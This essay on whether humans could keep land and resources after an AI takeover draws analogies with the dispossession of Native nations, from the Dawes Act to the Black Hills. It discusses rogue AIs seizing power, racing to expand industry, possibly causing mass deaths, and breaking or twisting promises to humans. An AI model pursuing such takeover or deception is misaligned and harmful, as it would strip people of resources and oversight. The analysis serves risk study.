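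Greater intelligence might not make bargaining easier. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one researcher imagines small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or the more sophisticated ones might compete to be the first to commit to demands they could not withdraw. The weaker states might refuse a complicated deal because they fear losing power under it later. The researcher isn't certain which would happen and says it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

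Soares thinks a single AI could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He attributes his disagreement with Christiano to this. Fast growth gives his view some support. If industry doubles every month, an AI with a year's head start has 4,096 times as much industry as its rival. It could pause for a month and still have 2,048 times as much, so it could spare people almost as easily as an AI with no rivals. If industry doubles every year, the same head start gives it only twice as much. The worst case for humans would be fast growth by several AIs that started at nearly the same time.

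If one AI won early, the race would end, but the winner might not spare people, since that would again depend on whether it cared about them. People might also die before it won. Greenblatt notes that if many different rogue AIs were trying to take power, it would be more likely that at least one would benefit from causing mass deaths, for example by starting a pandemic.

An agreement could also fail if one AI refused to join. Greenblatt argues that even if most AIs didn't want rapid industrial expansion, it would happen anyway if some of them did, unless the others made a deal with them or fought them. Suppose one AI has 1 unit of industry and doubles it every month, while the others have 99 units between them and don't expand. After seven months the first AI would have 128 units, more than all the others combined.

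A short pause to get people into shelters could therefore work despite some cheating, but keeping the Earth livable might take years or decades of restraint, and one defector could ruin the climate by itself. If the defector began with 1 per cent of the power humanity now uses and doubled its power use every month, it would reach 1,200 TW in just over a year, enough to warm the planet by around 2°C if the power came from reactors. The others could easily stop it in the first months if they noticed and were willing to fight. They might not be willing, just as the Crown had an army but did not want to pay for a war against its own colonists.

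### Losing resources to the highest bidder

People could also lose land and energy through competition, without any AI attacking them or seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. Firms that let AIs make decisions would outcompete firms that kept people in charge. As AIs replaced workers, wages would shrink, and people's spending would have less influence on what the economy produced. AI-run firms could then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew fast.

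By a rough calculation, an AI-run firm could far outbid a wheat farmer for land. A hectare of sunny farmland under Binder's panels would supply 400 kilowatts, or about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $70,000 at two cents per kilowatt-hour. A hectare of wheat yields perhaps 3.5 tonnes a year, worth about $800. Even after paying for the panels, the firm could offer $5,000 per hectare in annual rent, which no wheat farmer could match at today's prices. If farmers had to pay the same rent on the 0.6 hectares that feed each person, each person's food would cost an extra $3,000 a year, and billions of people live on less than that. Firms would presumably rent deserts first because land there costs almost nothing, so farmland rents might rise this far only once the deserts were full or the remaining desert was too far from the factories.

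Voters could pass laws to protect farmland, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep listening to them. Governments now need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. A government that got most of its revenue from AI-run firms would resemble an oil state, which can often ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Automated police could not refuse an order to evict someone. Companies would also use their growing wealth to lobby for laws that suited them.

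The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages would disappear but points out that people would still own land, shares and the AIs themselves, and would receive the income from them. If AIs did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people. The critic expects wealth and power to end up with a small number of humans rather than with none, unless the AIs are misaligned. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in advance. The critic thinks all humans losing power to well-aligned AIs is about ten times less likely than misaligned AIs causing a catastrophe or a few people seizing control.

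This argument is persuasive about the people at the top, but it offers little to a family that rents its home and owns no shares. For them, a few human landlords with AI-run firms as tenants might be no better than AI landlords. The proposed tax also relies on the governments whose loyalty is in doubt. Another version of the argument that the critic describes seems more plausible. In it, about 20 companies compete to sell AIs that flatter their users and play down the danger, and people who prefer honest AIs, and hand over less control, become a shrinking minority.

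Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises these scenarios for assuming that people would hardly resist. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, although past societies have often fought over new technology and changed its course. Some American voters have backed restrictions on data centres, which supports his point. But companies can build in another state or country, and a government that restricts AI may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Local resistance would protect people's land only if it spread faster than the industry could move.

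### Land lost through debt and sale

Settlers gained a lot of land through debt and sale. In 1803, President Thomas Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay what they owed. Two years later, the Choctaw ceded about four million acres for $50,500, of which $48,000 went to the merchants they owed.

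The Choctaw could sell their land only to the United States government. The British king had made a similar rule in 1763 to prevent fraud, but having a single buyer also kept prices low. AI-run firms that bid against one another would pay landowners much more, and could make some of them rich for as long as courts enforced their property rights.

Māori lost land even when buyers competed for it. In the 1860s, New Zealand's parliament ended the Crown's monopoly on buying Māori land and set up a court to turn communal ownership into titles that individuals could sell. Claimants had to pay for surveys and often spent weeks in town waiting for their cases, living on credit from storekeepers. If they stayed away, the court could award their land to someone else. Many of those who won had to sell the land to pay their debts from the case.

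## Whether humans left with a portion of the Earth could keep it

About 5 per cent of New Zealand is still Māori land. Many writers who doubt that an AI would kill everyone expect humans to end up with a far smaller share of resources than that, and to have no say over the rest. Humans would then survive only as long as the AI respected their share.

### How small a share, and of what

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman argues that humans could survive a takeover with a small share of resources. He thinks an AI could avoid confining them to the solar system or to simple technology while giving up little. Even a small share might be enormous. If an AI could reach 10^21 stars and left humans a billionth of them, they would have a trillion stars, more than the Milky Way contains.

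Soares thinks an AI is unlikely to let humanity live on in the solar system while permanently restricting human technology. But he doesn't rule out a small future for humanity on an asteroid turned into a computer, in a zoo kept by aliens, or perhaps around a single star. He hasn't tried to work out which is most likely, because he thinks the differences between them matter little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

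Shulman replies that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He says that if people will probably survive, telling them they will almost certainly die is misleading, as it would be for climate activists to say that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone. Soares suspects that people would care more about the distant future if they thought about it longer. Shulman is surely right to want different words for survival and death, though people could survive and still lose nearly everything else.

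Vladimir Nesov calls this outcome permanent disempowerment. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that it is likely if AI development continues on its present course, and that life might still be very good. Farm animals suffer because people want something from them, whereas a mature AI would want nothing from humans, so it would have no reason to make them miserable. But a fixed amount of matter can do only so much computing, so people who wanted to grow into minds as powerful as the AI's could not. Once the stars had burned out, a small stock of energy would also support fewer people for less time than a large one would.

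Such a loss of power could be permanent even if the AI treated people kindly. An emperor's subjects can wait for him to die, and a defeated country can rearm or find allies. But an AI need not die, and humans with a billionth of the resources could never catch up with an AI that had the rest. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic than Nesov, and says humans are unlikely to survive for long once AIs control the future.

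### What Native nations have left

The most thorough measurement of what land a dispossessed people kept is *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, Science, 2021), which compares the historical lands of Native nations in the 48 contiguous United States with their lands today. The paper draws on treaties, land-claim cases, government lists of ceded territory and the nations' own archives, and matches each tribe's past and present lands in 616,157 records.

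"Historical" means the earliest location the sources document for each tribe, often the land it held before its last forced move in the nineteenth century. The present-day figures come from census maps of reservations and other areas that the federal government or a state recognises.

| How the land is counted | Historical | Present day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, if any tribe was there | 7.01 million km² | 0.43 million km² | 93.9% |
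| Once for every tribe there | 54.9 million km² | About 0.6 million km² | 98.9% |

The two reductions differ because tribes often shared land or used it at different times. Suppose two tribes both used a valley of 100 square kilometres, and now one has 10 square kilometres of it and the other has none. The area of tribal land has fallen by 90 per cent, from 100 to 10 square kilometres. If each tribe's land is counted separately and then added together, the total has fallen by 95 per cent, from 200 to 10. In the historical records, each piece of land appears under nearly eight tribes on average, compared with about 1.4 today.

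Of the tribes in the historical records, 42.1 per cent have no recognised land now. The others have an average of 2.6 per cent of their former area, but a few tribes that kept much more than the rest raise that average. The median is 0.4 per cent. No tribe has as much land as it once did.

These figures are imprecise. The study mapped historical territory by county, which exaggerates the loss, because a tribe that used one corner of a county counts as having held all of it, and a few western counties are larger than Switzerland. Two other errors understate the loss. The records miss some historical land, and the present-day maps include a great deal of land, inside reservation boundaries and in Oklahoma, that non-Native people own. But the conclusion would hold even if the county method were badly wrong. If it made the median tribe's historical territory look ten times too large, that tribe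 would still have kept only 4 per cent.

Farrell and colleagues also asked whether the land tribes have left is worse than the land they held before. It gets nearly two more days a year above 100°F (38°C) and about 23 per cent less rain and snow, and it is 19 per cent less likely to lie over oil and gas. The results for farming were mixed. Present-day lands are lower and 29 per cent less rugged, which should make them easier to farm, and their soil contains about as much organic carbon as before. But they are flatter partly because tribes lost their mountains, many of which are now national forests and parks. Flat ground helps a farmer less if it is hot and dry, or if there is very little of it.

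### Reservations under the Dawes Act

The Dawes Act of 1887, which broke up reservations into private farms, accounts for a large part of the land Native Americans lost after the United States had promised to leave it alone. A comparison of two periods can't show how much they lost in total after that promise.

FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a page from a training course, explains that the Act originally gave 160 acres to each head of a household and 40 to each child. A couple with three children would get 280 acres. If 500 such families lived on a reservation of a million acres, they would get 140,000 acres, and the government would declare the other 860,000 "surplus." The fewer people had survived war and disease, the more surplus there was. The government sold some of this land and paid the tribes for it, and simply opened some to homesteaders.

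Surplus land made up most of the loss, but families lost many of the private farms too. The National Archives notes that children often inherited land they couldn't farm because they were away at boarding school, and that other plots passed to so many heirs that each share was too small to use.

The total loss is usually given as 90 million acres, which matches FEMA's numbers. An encyclopedia entry, *Dawes General Allotment Act*, says that 52 million acres remained in 1934, not 48 million, and the National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* puts the loss at more than 86 million. By either count, tribes lost more than three fifths of the land in 47 years.

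Some tribes had treaties that should have prevented this. Under an 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache, no sale of their reservation was valid unless three quarters of the adult men signed. Congress opened the reservation to settlers in 1900 without enough signatures. When the tribes sued, the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress could pass laws that conflicted with its treaties. It described the sale, for which the government paid $2 million, as "a mere change in the form of investment" of the tribes' property. The 1900 law set aside 480,000 acres for the tribes to graze in common, but Congress opened that land to settlers too in 1906.

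### The Black Hills

The Lakota and related peoples, whom the government called the Sioux, had a stronger bargaining position. They had fought the army in the Powder River country in 1866 and 1867 to keep settlers off their land, and Teaching American History's *Are Treaties Perpetual?* describes them as negotiating from strength. The Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868 reserved what is now western South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation." It also required three quarters of the adult men to sign any later sale.

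In July 1874, Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led about a thousand men into the Black Hills to look for a site for a fort. Smithsonian magazine's *Ulysses S. Grant Launched an Illegal War Against the Plains Indians* reports that he also brought two prospectors at his own expense, and they found gold. Thousands of miners followed. According to the Newberry Library's *Black Hills Gold Rush*, many of them used a popular map from the Chicago publisher Rand McNally to get there.

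At first the army tried to keep the miners out, as the treaty required. According to the Supreme Court's 1980 opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation*, reproduced by FindLaw, Sioux leaders knew about the gold and wanted at least $70 million for the hills, far more than the $6 million on offer. According to the same opinion, President Grant decided in November 1875 that soldiers should stop resisting the miners, because resistance only made them keener, and that the decision should stay confidential.

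The government then ordered Sioux hunters to return to the reservation by the end of January 1876, though the treaty allowed them to hunt where they were and winter made the journey impossible. The army treated those who stayed out as enemies. The Sioux beat Custer at the Little Bighorn in June, but the army wore them down and took the weapons and horses of those who surrendered, which left them dependent on government rations. In August, Congress refused to fund any more food unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Only 10 per cent of the adult men signed the agreement, not the three quarters the treaty required, but Congress still made it law in 1877.

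The Sioux could not challenge this in court until Congress passed a special act in 1920. They lost their first case in 1942 and won in 1980. The Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the hills in 1877, plus about $88 million in interest at 5 per cent a year. The Sioux have never accepted the money and still claim the land.

### Why the promises did not last

In both cases, outsiders found new uses for the land after the government had promised it to somebody else. Few settlers wanted the Black Hills in 1868, but that changed within months of the discovery of gold. Railways made the plains reservations more attractive to farmers. This still happens. Inside Climate News' *America's Mining Future Echoes Its Colonial Past* reports that companies have now found lithium in the Black Hills, where earlier miners came for gold and uranium. It also reports that about one in ten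 proposed American lithium mines is within 10 miles of a reservation, although reservations cover only 2 per cent of the country. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the land within 10 miles of a reservation covers much more than 2 per cent.

Each new use led the government to decide again whether to keep its word. If the chance of breaking a promise is p at each decision, the chance that the promise survives n decisions is:

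$$P = (1-p)^n$$

If each new Congress, elected every two years, had a 2 per cent chance of breaking a treaty, the treaty would have only an even chance of lasting 68 years. Each Congress was free to break a treaty that earlier ones had kept, and land that settlers had occupied was very hard to get back.

The United States could keep promises to people who were able to punish it for breaking them. In 1869, a year after the Fort Laramie treaty, Congress promised to repay the government's Civil War bonds in gold, and the government did so. Bondholders who felt cheated could have refused to lend again. The Sioux had made war expensive in 1867, but by the autumn of 1876 many of them had no horses or guns and depended on the government for food.

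Native people in California had even less power to enforce the agreements they signed. In 1851 and 1852, their representatives signed 18 treaties that promised about 7.5 million acres of reservations. The Senate never ratified them, according to High Country News' *What California Owes for Native Land*. Congress instead provided at most 125,000 acres of temporary reservations, and the government had abandoned all but two of these reservations by the late 1860s.

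### Whether an AI would keep its word

An AI could also find new uses for land it had left to humans. Suppose it left them the Earth when it mainly wanted sunlight, of which the Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion. If it later learned to turn any matter completely into energy, which nobody knows how to do on a large scale, it might want mass instead. The Earth has about three millionths of the solar system's mass, so its share of what the AI wanted would be about 6,600 times as large as before.

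That would still be a tiny share, and discoveries of this kind might stop. An AI that had learned everything useful about physics would make no more of them, whereas prospectors could always hope to find another mineral. But the Earth could also become more valuable as other resources ran out. An AI that had used up most of the matter within reach might reconsider taking a planet it had once thought too small to bother with.

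Humans would be at least as badly placed as the Sioux to enforce a bargain. Any bargaining power humans had before the takeover would be gone afterward. If they lived in shelters and ate food grown under the AI's lamps, the AI could take their land by cutting off the electricity. People who could still grow their own food outdoors would be harder to coerce, but an AI might find it easier to provide shelters than a livable planet.

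The best reason to expect an AI to do better than Congress is that it might be much more consistent. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Software can keep exact copies of its goals and check itself against them, and designers could test an AI's behaviour in many simulated situations before relying on it. For a promise to have an even chance of lasting the Sun's remaining 5 billion years, the chance of breaking it would have to be below about one in 7 billion a year. No government has been nearly that reliable, but an AI that could correct its own errors conceivably might be.

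Stable goals would protect humans only if the AI's goals included protecting them. The members of Congress changed constantly, but for most of a century Congress wanted to provide land for settlers. It agreed to the 1868 treaty because fighting the Sioux was costly, and abandoned it when the Black Hills became valuable enough to fight for. A government whose goals never changed could have done the same. An AI that spared humans because it wanted to trade with them, or feared how others might react, would likewise have reason to stop once that motive no longer applied.

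Whether humans could keep their portion depends on whether the AI would value people, or keeping its word, for its own sake. Nesov thinks that training on human writing might produce about as much goodwill towards us as we would feel towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. He expects this goodwill to last indefinitely if the AIs could keep their successors' values from drifting. A commenter on his post calls this equilibrium "very fragile", because we would die out if the AIs valued us even slightly less than other uses of the same resources. Another commenter points to the treatment of indigenous peoples and asks why AIs trained on human data would behave better than humans have.

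Many people today would probably feel as the octopus comparison suggests. But many Americans also sympathized with the Sioux, and their sympathy didn't stop the miners. The AI would have an easier choice than the United States did, because it would give up much less. Native nations held 138 million acres in 1887, about 7 per cent of the contiguous United States. But even a small area can be tempting if it contains something rare. The Black Hills are less than a thousandth of the country, and a single mine there eventually produced about 40 million ounces of gold.

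An AI with stable goals might still interpret a promise in a way that people would hate. In the comments on his post, Nesov suggests that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone now alive die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. As the AI interpreted the promise, it would have kept humanity going. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Lone Wolf* when it treated money as an acceptable substitute for land.

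### How tribes have recovered land

Native nations outlasted the policies meant to dissolve them. Congress ended allotment in 1934, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says the same law restored tribal authority over reservations and returned the remaining land to tribal ownership. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma still existed for purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never clearly abolished it. The ruling gave the Creek Nation legal authority but not ownership of the land.

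Tribes have also recovered a little of the Black Hills. AP's *Tribes sue to halt exploratory drilling in Black Hills* (2026) reports that they bought parts of Pe' Sla, a sacred meadow, in 2012, 2015 and 2018. In 2016 the Forest Service agreed to a two-mile protective zone around it. But in February 2026 the agency allowed a company to drill for graphite, a mineral used in batteries, about 0.6 miles from the meadow. Truthout's *How Indigenous Organizers Defeated Plans to Mine a Sacred Black Hills Site* reports that the agency used a faster procedure to skip a full environmental review.

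Officials had again approved a new use for land near a place they had promised to protect. This time the tribes and their allies could do something about it. Protesters went to the site, and nine tribes, an Indigenous advocacy group and environmental organisations sued. On 4 May a federal judge halted the drilling for two weeks. The company withdrew its plan within days, according to CBS News' *South Dakota mining company cancels Black Hills graphite drilling project*.

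Courts don't always help. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a Nevada tribe's $208 million claim against the federal government. The tribe warned that the lower court's ruling would reduce its homelands to "useless sand without water" (Owens, 2026, *High Court Won't Hear Tribe's $208M Breach Of Trust Dispute*). The commission that Congress set up in 1946 to settle older land claims could award money but could not return land.

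The tribes' victories depended on their living in the same society as the people who had taken their land. Native Americans can vote, hire lawyers, buy property and persuade their neighbours, and federal agencies usually obey judges who rule against them. Humans would need similar ways to defend their land after a takeover. A human court could help them only if the AI chose to obey it, and the AI could overrule its own courts whenever their decisions became inconvenient.

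Humans might be more likely to keep their portion if several AIs needed rules to settle their own disputes. If those rules also protected human property, an AI that seized it might alarm the others, and some of them might take the humans' side. But American investors kept trusting the government's bonds even after it broke its treaties with the Sioux. The AIs might similarly keep their promises to one another and break their promises to humans, unless at least one powerful AI cared enough to object.

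The Sioux took 103 years to win their case over the Black Hills. They could keep pursuing it because they still had other land to live on and later generations could continue it. If humans lost the only part of the Earth where they could live, they would need a court that could act before the land was gone.
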